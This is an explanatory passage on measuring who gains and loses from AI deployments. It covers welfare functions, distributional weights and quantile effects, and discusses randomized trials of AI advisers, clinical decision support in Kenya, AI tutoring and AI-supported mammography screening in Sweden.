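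In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values, corrected for multiple tests, of 0.02 for the gap, 0.02 for the loss among low performers and 0.09 for the gain among high performers. The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. A few owners with very large profits make the average for high performers noisy, and in the working paper the interval for the high performers' gain ran from −0.02 to 0.38 SD. The gap also shrank from 0.27 SD in the working paper to just over 0.20 SD in the journal. All these figures rely on owners' reports about their own businesses over two months.

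### When weaker workers gain most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a large software company that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during live chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. For the top agents, the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passes on the best agents' habits, so the best agents have little to learn from it.

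Managers chose which agents got access first, rather than assigning it at random, so the researchers compared agents before and after they got access with colleagues who did not yet have it. Regression to the mean could also distort the results, because agents who have just had a bad few months tend to recover anyway, and those who have just had a good few months tend to slip. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting the productivity of three skill groups over time. All three groups improved after the launch, which regression to the mean would not produce.

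A randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had a similar result for the lowest-rated agents and a worse one for the highest-rated. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience, about half of whom got an AI assistant for four weeks. The average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell by an estimated 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top agents were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led top agents to switch between chats more, which left customers waiting.

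The estimate for the weakest agents is probably too high. Among those with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the effect that Ni and colleagues attribute to the AI. Some of those agents must have been in the bottom fifth partly because of bad luck and would have recovered without help. The same problem could exaggerate the losses among the strongest agents.

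Otis and colleagues suggest that weaker workers gained in customer support but lost in Kenya because the tasks differed. A support agent gets a suggested reply to one question, and most of the suggestions are useful. A shop owner gets two dozen ideas about every part of the business and has to work out which ones fit. People with weak judgement benefit when nearly all the advice is good but can lose when they have to pick. This explanation fits the evidence, although the studies also differ in country, occupation and length.

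Productivity can rise without welfare rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers became politer to support agents and that fewer new agents quit, which both suggest better working lives. But they had no data on wages, and a company that needs fewer hours to resolve each issue might eventually hire fewer people.

### Social welfare functions

Suppose an agency trusts the Kenyan figures and has to decide whether to offer the adviser to everyone. It needs a rule for weighing the losses of weaker businesses against the gains of stronger ones. A social welfare function is such a rule: it turns everyone's individual welfare into one judgement about the population. A common version takes each person's income $y_i$, converts it to a welfare score and averages the scores:

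$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(y_i), \qquad u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} \quad (\text{or } \ln y \text{ if } \varepsilon = 1)$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the degree of inequality aversion. At $\varepsilon = 0$, every dollar counts the same. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an extra dollar counts three times as much for someone on \$100 as for someone on \$300, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ it counts nine times as much. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, all the weight shifts to the poorest person.

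The scores themselves have no natural unit. In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed converting them back into money by asking what income, if everybody had it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. He called this the equally distributed equivalent income:

$$y_{EDE} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

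The formula gives the ordinary mean at $\varepsilon = 0$, the geometric mean at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the harmonic mean at $\varepsilon = 2$. Atkinson's index of inequality is the proportion by which the result falls short of the ordinary mean.

In a hypothetical example, two business owners earn \$100 and \$300 a month. An AI adviser lowers the poorer owner's income by 10%, to \$90, and raises the richer owner's by 15%, to \$345.

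| Inequality aversion | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$200.00 | \$217.50 | +8.75% |
| 1 | \$173.20 | \$176.20 | +1.7% |
| 2 | \$150.00 | \$142.80 | −4.8% |

The change in welfare goes from positive to negative at an inequality aversion of about 1.2. People who agree about every fact should therefore conclude that the adviser improved welfare if their aversion is below that value, and that it reduced welfare if their aversion is above it.

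One way to find your own value for inequality aversion is to imagine taking a dollar from the owner on \$300 to give to the owner on \$100, and to ask how much of it you would accept losing on the way. With a value of 1 you would accept losing up to 67 cents, and with 2 up to 89. Your answer combines a belief about how much less a dollar does for people who have more with an ethical view about whether the worse off should have priority even when the benefit is the same. Two people can therefore choose the same value for different reasons.

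The uncertainty in the trial matters as much as the choice of $\varepsilon$. If the richer owner gained nothing, the mean would fall by 2.5% and the adviser would lower welfare for any value of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the richer owner has to gain more than 11% for welfare to rise. The high performers' gain is the least certain figure in the Kenyan trial, and a small change in it could reverse the decision.

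### Weights in government appraisal

Some governments use the same idea to appraise public spending and regulation. The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guidance on appraisal, describes multiplying each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{the group's income}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

It sets $\varepsilon$ at 1.3 and uses household income adjusted for household size. In the United States, the White House budget office rewrote Circular A-4, its instructions to federal agencies for analysing regulations, in November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to use weights of this kind with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one, under which agencies add up dollars without weights and describe separately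 who gains and who loses.

A difference of 0.1 can decide a case. For the two business owners, whose median income is \$200, the weights give the following results.

| Method | Poorer owner's loss of \$10 | Richer owner's gain of \$45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | −10.0 | +45.0 | +35.0 |
| Weights with $\varepsilon$ = 1.3 | −24.6 | +26.6 | +1.9 |
| Weights with $\varepsilon$ = 1.4 | −26.4 | +25.5 | −0.9 |

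The adviser just passes with the British figure and just fails with the American one. Atkinson's formula turns negative at about 1.2, which is below both figures. The weights are accurate only for small changes, because they count all of the richer owner's \$45 gain as if she were still at her starting income, though each extra dollar is worth slightly less to her than the last. Income changes of 10% or 15% are large enough for this to matter, so it is better to compute welfare before and after the deployment than to multiply gains and losses by weights.

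The marginal value of public funds is a way to compare programmes without fixing the weights in advance. The economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser made it popular with a 2020 study of 133 American policies. It divides what a programme is worth to the people it affects by its net cost to the government, including any later change in tax revenue:

$$\text{MVPF} = \frac{\text{beneficiaries' willingness to pay}}{\text{net cost to the government}}$$

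Suppose a farm chatbot costs the government \$8 per farmer, raises later tax receipts by \$2 and is worth \$12 to each farmer. Its net cost is \$6, so its marginal value of public funds is 2. A cash grant to poorer households might have a value of 0.9, because some recipients work a little less and so pay less tax. The chatbot is the better use of money unless society values a dollar for a grant recipient more than 2.2 times as much as a dollar for a farmer. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1.3, it does so if the farmers earn more than about 1.85 times as much as the recipients. The decision-maker can then state openly how much more weight to give a dollar for the poorer group.

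Willingness to pay can be a misleading measure of benefit when users misjudge the product. A Kenyan business owner might have paid for an AI adviser that would reduce her profits. Counting the amount she was willing to pay as a benefit would record her loss as a gain, so in such cases the evaluator should use the measured effect on income.

### Should appraisal use weights at all?

An analyst who leaves out the weights is still weighting everyone's dollars equally, and most people would not defend valuing a dollar the same for a street vendor and a millionaire. People often complain that nobody elected the analyst to decide how much a poor person's dollar counts. As with index weights, the better remedy is to report where the conclusion changes, here at an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.2, and let the people responsible for the decision say whether their own value is higher or lower.

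Other economists object that taxes and benefits can redistribute income more cheaply than individual projects can. If an AI adviser creates \$35 of extra income, they argue, the government should launch it, tax the richer owner \$15 and give that money to the poorer one, which would leave both better off than before. The argument is strong if the transfer takes place. In practice, a company that launches an adviser does not compensate the people it misleads, and a government may not know who they are.

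Taxes also have a cost, because people respond to them by earning less or hiding income. That cost sets an upper limit on sensible weights. If it costs richer taxpayers \$1.50 to get a dollar to a poor household through the tax system, no project should take more than \$1.50 from them to deliver the same dollar. Without such a limit, weights can justify very wasteful projects. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1.4, a \$1 gain for one person outweighs a \$5 loss for someone with 3.2 times the income.

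Income is also an imperfect guide to who is badly off, because it leaves out things like illness. An evaluator with health data can apply the same formulas to equivalent income instead.

### How many people did it harm?

Atkinson's measure needs only a list of incomes with the AI system and a list without it, and a randomized trial provides both. Researchers can also compare the lists position by position. Rank the control group from poorest to richest, do the same with the treated group, and compare the people one tenth of the way up each ranking. The difference is the quantile effect at the 10th percentile. In general, if $F_1$ and $F_0$ are the distributions of the outcome with and without access, the effect at position $\tau$ is

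$$q(\tau) = F_1^{-1}(\tau) - F_0^{-1}(\tau)$$

In Kenya, Otis and colleagues compared the distributions of results with and without the AI adviser, separately for the low-performing and high-performing halves of their sample. Among low performers, results were lower with the adviser along much of the range, so the average loss did not come from a few extreme cases.

A quantile effect need not be the effect on the person at that position, though people often read it that way, because the people at the 10th percentile of the two groups may be of different sorts. Suppose a trial offers a chatbot to some maize farmers. Farmers without it earn \$100, \$200, \$300 or \$400 in equal numbers, and farmers with it earn \$120, \$220, \$320 or \$420. Every quantile is \$20 higher. The table gives two explanations that fit these results equally well.

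| Farmer | Without the chatbot | With it, if everyone gains | With it, if one farmer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$100 | \$120 | \$220 |
| B | \$200 | \$220 | \$320 |
| C | \$300 | \$320 | \$420 |
| D | \$400 | \$420 | \$120 |

In the last column, the chatbot makes a quarter of farmers much worse off. No trial of this kind, however large, can distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody can observe the same farmer both with and without the chatbot in the same season.

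A trial does limit how many people the AI could have harmed. Suppose 60% of pupils pass an exam without an AI tutor and 70% pass with it. The tutor can only have harmed pupils who fail with it, so it harmed at most 30%. It may also have harmed nobody, if 10% of pupils passed because of it and the rest were unaffected. To get a single figure, researchers need a further assumption, such as that the tutor never makes a pupil fail or that it leaves everyone's rank unchanged. Advice that misleads some shop owners breaks both assumptions.

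Subgroup results help narrow the range for the share of people harmed. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 75% in one half of the pupils and falls from 70% to 65% in the other, the overall rate still rises from 60% to 70%, but the tutor must have harmed at least 5% of the second half. By the same reasoning, if the average loss among Kenya's low performers is real, the adviser made at least some of them worse off. Otis and colleagues also used machine learning to sort owners by predicted effect. The half with the lower predicted effects lost 0.27 SD on average and the other half gained 0.35 SD. This is strong evidence that the adviser helped some businesses and harmed others, but it does not show what share of owners lost.

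Whether that share matters is an ethical question. Atkinson's measure gives the same answer for both columns of the farmers' table because it does not track individual farmers. Someone who thinks making one person worse off is more serious than failing to help another will want to know which column is true. A regulator deciding whether to approve a medical chatbot might reasonably take that view.

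### Scoring the same mistakes in two ways

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to poor people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). It had money for only 29% of the people who registered and no up-to-date record of anyone's income. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, 2022) helped build a system that estimated each person's poverty from their mobile phone use. They trained it on survey data, then compared how well it and simpler methods found the poorest 29%.

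| Method | Accuracy | Share of the poorest 29% it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59% | 70% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 61% | 67% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 65% | 61% |
| The poorest occupations | 66% | 59% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 69% | 53% |

These methods look similar when judged by accuracy. Even random selection is right 59% of the time, because most people are not among the poorest 29% and most of those people would not be selected. The phone system was still the best method available, although it missed more than half of the poorest 29%.

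Neither column shows how poor the missed people were. The cut-off was about \$1.18 a day. Suppose one method wrongly leaves out a man on \$1.15 and pays a woman on \$1.25 instead, while another leaves out someone on \$0.60 and pays someone on \$3. Both methods make two errors, so their accuracy scores are the same. But if the payment is worth \$0.30 a day and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the second method's errors reduce welfare by more than 18 times as much as the first's.

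Aiken and colleagues therefore also scored each method with a social welfare function of the form used above. They held the budget at \$4 million for 154,238 registrants and varied how many people received a payment. In the rural programme, the phone system produced the most welfare of the methods they compared. In a simulated nationwide programme, the results were closer. An index of household possessions missed 46% of the poorest group, the phone system missed 50% and choosing the poorest cantons missed 52%, yet all three reached about the same maximum welfare. With a suitable number of recipients, every method beat sharing the money equally, which would have given each registrant about \$26.

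This calculation covers only people who could have entered the system. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. In a national survey, households that gave no phone number lived on \$1.75 a day per person, compared with \$2.56 for those that gave one. Among phone users, the researchers found that the system was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. That comparison left out women without phones, and a welfare function that covers only registrants gives them a weight of zero.

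### Inferring weights from whom a programme serves

The Togolese government said it wanted to reach the poorest. Many organisations never say whom they value most, but their choices can be a clue. If an agency gives an AI tutor to a pupil who will gain 10 points rather than to one who would gain 30, it is acting as if a point for the first pupil were worth at least three times as much as a point for the second.

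Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They first use a trial to estimate how much each kind of household gains from a programme. Then they look for the weights that best explain the order in which the programme served people. The value of serving household $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

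Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's gain on outcome $j$, such as health or schooling, and $b_j$ is the programme's value for that outcome. The programme's value for serving a household regardless of results is $a$, and $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight on households with characteristics $x_i$. Without the first step, an analyst could easily misread the priorities. A programme that serves poor households first may give them more weight, or it may weight everyone equally and serve those who gain most. If the poor gain far more than the rich, the weights could even be higher for the rich.

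The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. Indigenous households were more likely to receive it, but they also benefited so much more from it that the allocation gives no sign of a higher welfare weight on them, and if anything suggests a lower one. An earlier version of the work, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated the weight on indigenous households at 11.7% below that on others, though the figure depends on the estimation method. The programme seemed to put extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, and Mexicans surveyed in 2023 had similar priorities.

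Who should get priority also depends on the weight given to each outcome. According to Björkegren and colleagues, a government that cared only about schooling should have given priority to richer households, while one that cared only about consumption should have favoured indigenous ones. They also found that the programme's weights on consumption, health and schooling differed from those of parents. Whether a government should override parents in this way is an open ethical question, though many of the Mexicans surveyed supported it.

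The method requires a trial that includes people the programme would turn away, because otherwise nobody knows what they would have gained. The analyst must also decide which characteristics might be grounds for favouring someone. If officials discriminate by race and the analyst leaves race out, the bias may appear as a preference for people at some income level instead. The weights describe priorities consistent with a programme's choices, which may not be the priorities anyone intended. An agency that launched the hypothetical business adviser to both owners would be accepting a \$10 loss for the poorer owner in return for a \$45 gain for the richer one, even if nobody there had compared the two.

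## Randomized trials of AI services

Comparing an AI service's gains with its losses requires measuring both, and randomly assigning access is the most reliable way to do that. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), one in five trials that economists register in 2026 is on course to involve AI, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. Medical researchers also run such trials. In Kenya, they tested nearly the same tool twice, first measuring what clinicians wrote and then what happened to their patients.

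### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients never see a doctor, only a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In January 2025 Penda launched a new version of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes in the background, while the clinician still makes every decision. It shows a green tick when it has no concerns and a yellow bell when it has advice, which the clinician can open or ignore. For a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

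*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool, which Penda gave to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study had 108 doctors, who did not know that it concerned an AI tool, review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, the seven weeks from the start of March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

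The tool had much less effect in its first month because clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could easily have been chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked on resolving alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. The 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching campaign.

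The doctors also rated the notes rather than the care itself. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters a visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A fuller note can make care look better even if the treatment was the same. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

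Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted a prescription and got one.

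### Counting treatment failures

The second trial measured whether treatment worked. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit. Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which group a patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Treatment failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

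The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that the notes recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that they recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

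The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. When the event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures. The unadjusted ratio is 1.08. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had eight more failures than the other group.

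### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The mix of clinics differed between the two groups of patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. There were only about six clinicians per clinic, so randomizing clinicians can easily produce such gaps by chance. If patients at some clinics are sicker or return sooner, the group with more of those patients would have more failures even if the tool had no effect.

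Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result. In both of them, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row because most of the patients in the AI group attended clinic A, where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their results, but a difference in clinic mix is the most likely cause.

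The adjusted figure is the better guide because it mostly compares patients who attended the same clinic. However, it is based on fewer than 200 failures, and its interval includes no effect. The trial's estimates favour the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomizing separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study.

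### Randomizing clinicians, and how many patients that takes

Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians rather than patients. Randomizing patients would have balanced the clinics almost perfectly, but clinicians treating both groups would have applied what they learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group, and the trial would have understated the effect. Korom and colleagues had earlier seen signs of such learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes.

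The price is a loss of information. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician tell researchers less than 90 patients of 90 different clinicians. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ measures how alike one clinician's patients are, from 0 to 1. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 90 patients each and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a $\rho$ of only 0.006. Even that slight resemblance makes 90 patients worth 60.

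Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare a failure rate of $p_0$ without the tool with $p_1$ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The squared difference in the denominator matters most, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample.

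| Failures per 1,000 without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group | Patients per group with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 15 | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 20 | 18 | 73,000 | 110,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of failures (the first row), but their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (the second row). With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect that small. A more cautious version of the formula, which assumes the 2% rate in both groups, gives 12,300 patients for the second row instead of 10,800.

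Hospital admissions and deaths are better measures of harm, but they are rarer still. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in admissions or deaths. The team and its partners decided not to extend their trial.

### What the null result rules out

A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but people often misread it as proof of no effect. The 2026 trial makes both a halving of treatment failures and a large increase unlikely, since the interval for the adjusted difference runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Anything between those limits remains possible, including a worthwhile benefit.

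Suppose the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients. Running the model costs about 4 cents a patient, so preventing each failure would cost \$8. Penda handles 400,000 visits a year, so it would have 2,000 fewer failures. Agweyu and colleagues also found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool, which would more than cover the cost of the model, though not of the software and staff around it. A clinic manager could reasonably keep the tool on these figures, even if a medical journal reports that nobody has shown it helps patients.

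The manager would also want to know whether the tool takes up more of clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In a busy clinic, three extra minutes a visit means longer queues, and some patients might give up and go home. In the 2026 trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have disappeared as clinicians got used to the tool.

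The trial provides little evidence about rare, serious harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group were admitted to hospital or died, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase in deaths. Penda's clinics had frequent audits and a strong quality programme before they adopted AI Consult, so a similar tool might help more where care is worse.

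### Better decisions without better health

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and plans in both studies, but researchers did not detect a benefit to patients in either. The University of Birmingham put the first finding in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Low power explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or a fever get better within two weeks, whatever the clinician prescribes. If most errors cause no visible harm in that time, preventing an eighth of them will produce little measurable benefit.

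A 14-day follow-up would miss the benefit of preventing errors that cause harm over years, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated. But clinicians with the tool were no better at finding high blood pressure, newly diagnosing it in 4.7% of the adults in their group, against 5.5% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with a fever was also similar, at 76% with the tool and 79% without it.

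Clinicians often did not take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it better reflects what would happen if a health ministry simply switched the software on than the 2025 study does. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Alerts were not displaying reliably at the time, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

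Agweyu and colleagues point out that a tool that advises on every complaint has no single disease to measure, whereas a trial of a heart drug can count heart attacks. Researchers can use a broad outcome such as treatment failure instead, but it includes many patients whom the tool could never have helped.

Running the software silently in the comparison group, as Penda did in 2025, lets researchers compare only the visits in which a red alert appeared or would have appeared, leaving out the many where the tool had nothing important to add. Diagnostic errors fell by 32% in the selected visits, twice the overall reduction. But clinicians who learn from the tool trigger fewer alerts, so the two sets of visits gradually become less alike.

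### Tutors, and when to set the test

In education, the same AI system can look helpful or harmful depending on whether pupils can use it during the test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils in Turkey. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. According to an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. Once the AI was taken away, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most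 of that loss, but its pupils' gains in practice did not lead to a matching gain in skill.

Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch", and an experiment with 211 American undergraduates gives some support to this. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. All the students then took a test, and a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI. Those who could use AI at first scored 0.27 SD higher on both tests.

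The essays show why the timing matters. Contractor and Reyes divided the students who had used AI into those who mostly had it write for them and those who mostly asked it to explain things, then compared each group with students who had no access.

| Students | Essay quality with AI | Essay quality a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write for them | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Asked AI to explain | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |

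A teacher who marked only the first essays would have concluded that the first group had benefited most. The +0.22 estimate is imprecise. Students also chose how to use the AI, so the two types of student may have differed in other ways. The lottery shows that access helped on average, but not that asking for explanations was the reason.

The students also spent about half an hour on the task whether or not they had AI, whereas a pupil at home can use AI to finish sooner and do something else. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a non-randomized study of Chinese schools, found higher homework scores, shorter homework times and lower exam scores after pupils adopted AI. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found that studying with AI displaced other study and left exam results unchanged on average.

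Whether a trial's test should allow AI depends on what the trial is meant to measure. If the aim is for pupils to understand mathematics, they should be tested without AI, ideally some weeks after they stop using it. A customer-support agent who will have an AI assistant every working day should be tested with it, because neither the employer nor the customer cares how the agent performs without it. Schooling is harder to classify, because pupils will probably have AI for the rest of their lives. But they also need to be able to tell when it is wrong, and a test with AI doesn't show whether they can.

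Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports learning gains from a large trial in Sierra Leone. Google researchers and the organisation Fab AI randomized 48 mathematics classrooms in 12 junior secondary schools, with 1,763 pupils. In half of the classrooms, teachers spent two of the four weekly lessons on Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks pupils questions and leads them towards the answer. Pupils worked in pairs, and the teacher opened and closed each lesson. The AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so these pupils got no extra teaching time. After eight weeks they scored 0.26 SD higher than the other pupils on a test that an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked.

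The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which is very wide for so many pupils. Clustering is again the reason, since there were only 48 classrooms and pupils in the same classroom share a teacher, a timetable and classmates. Randomizing about 300 pupils individually would have given an interval of roughly the same width.

Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, with the effect growing by about 0.20 SD for each additional SD in starting score. If that pattern holds for the lowest scores, pupils who started 1.3 SD below the average gained nothing, and those further behind did worse than they would have without the programme. Google's researchers write that they want weaker pupils to gain more, and suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers hold some pupils back. A school system that gives priority to its weakest pupils could reasonably prefer a programme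 that helps them more, even if its average effect is smaller.

Google equates the average gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* similarly equates a gain of about 0.3 SD from a six-week programme in Nigeria to nearly two years. These conversions divide the effect by the progress that pupils in poorer countries typically make in a year, which is small, so the results depend as much on ordinary schooling as on AI. The Nigerian test also included questions on AI and digital skills, which the programme taught. The gain in English, the programme's main subject, was 0.23 SD. The sessions took place after school, so the pupils who attended got more teaching as well as a chatbot.

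Contractor and Reyes combined 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD, though results varied widely and included losses. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach. Evaluators should therefore be wary of claims about "AI tutoring" that don't specify what the tutor will not do for the learner.

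### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists' decisions are easier to study than those of clinical officers, because software can handle each scan separately and researchers can randomize individual patients. Sweden's MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

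The trial's main outcome was interval cancers rather than the number of cancers that screening finds, because finding more is not always better. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman, and finding them leads to needless surgery and worry. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the cancers that screening missed.

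*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, and the top of the confidence interval is just below that limit.

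The trial does not establish the claim, reported by the cancer news site ecancer, that AI reduced the rate of cancer diagnosis in the years after screening by 12%. There were roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap that size often arises by chance. By the formula above, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to confirm a 12% reduction.

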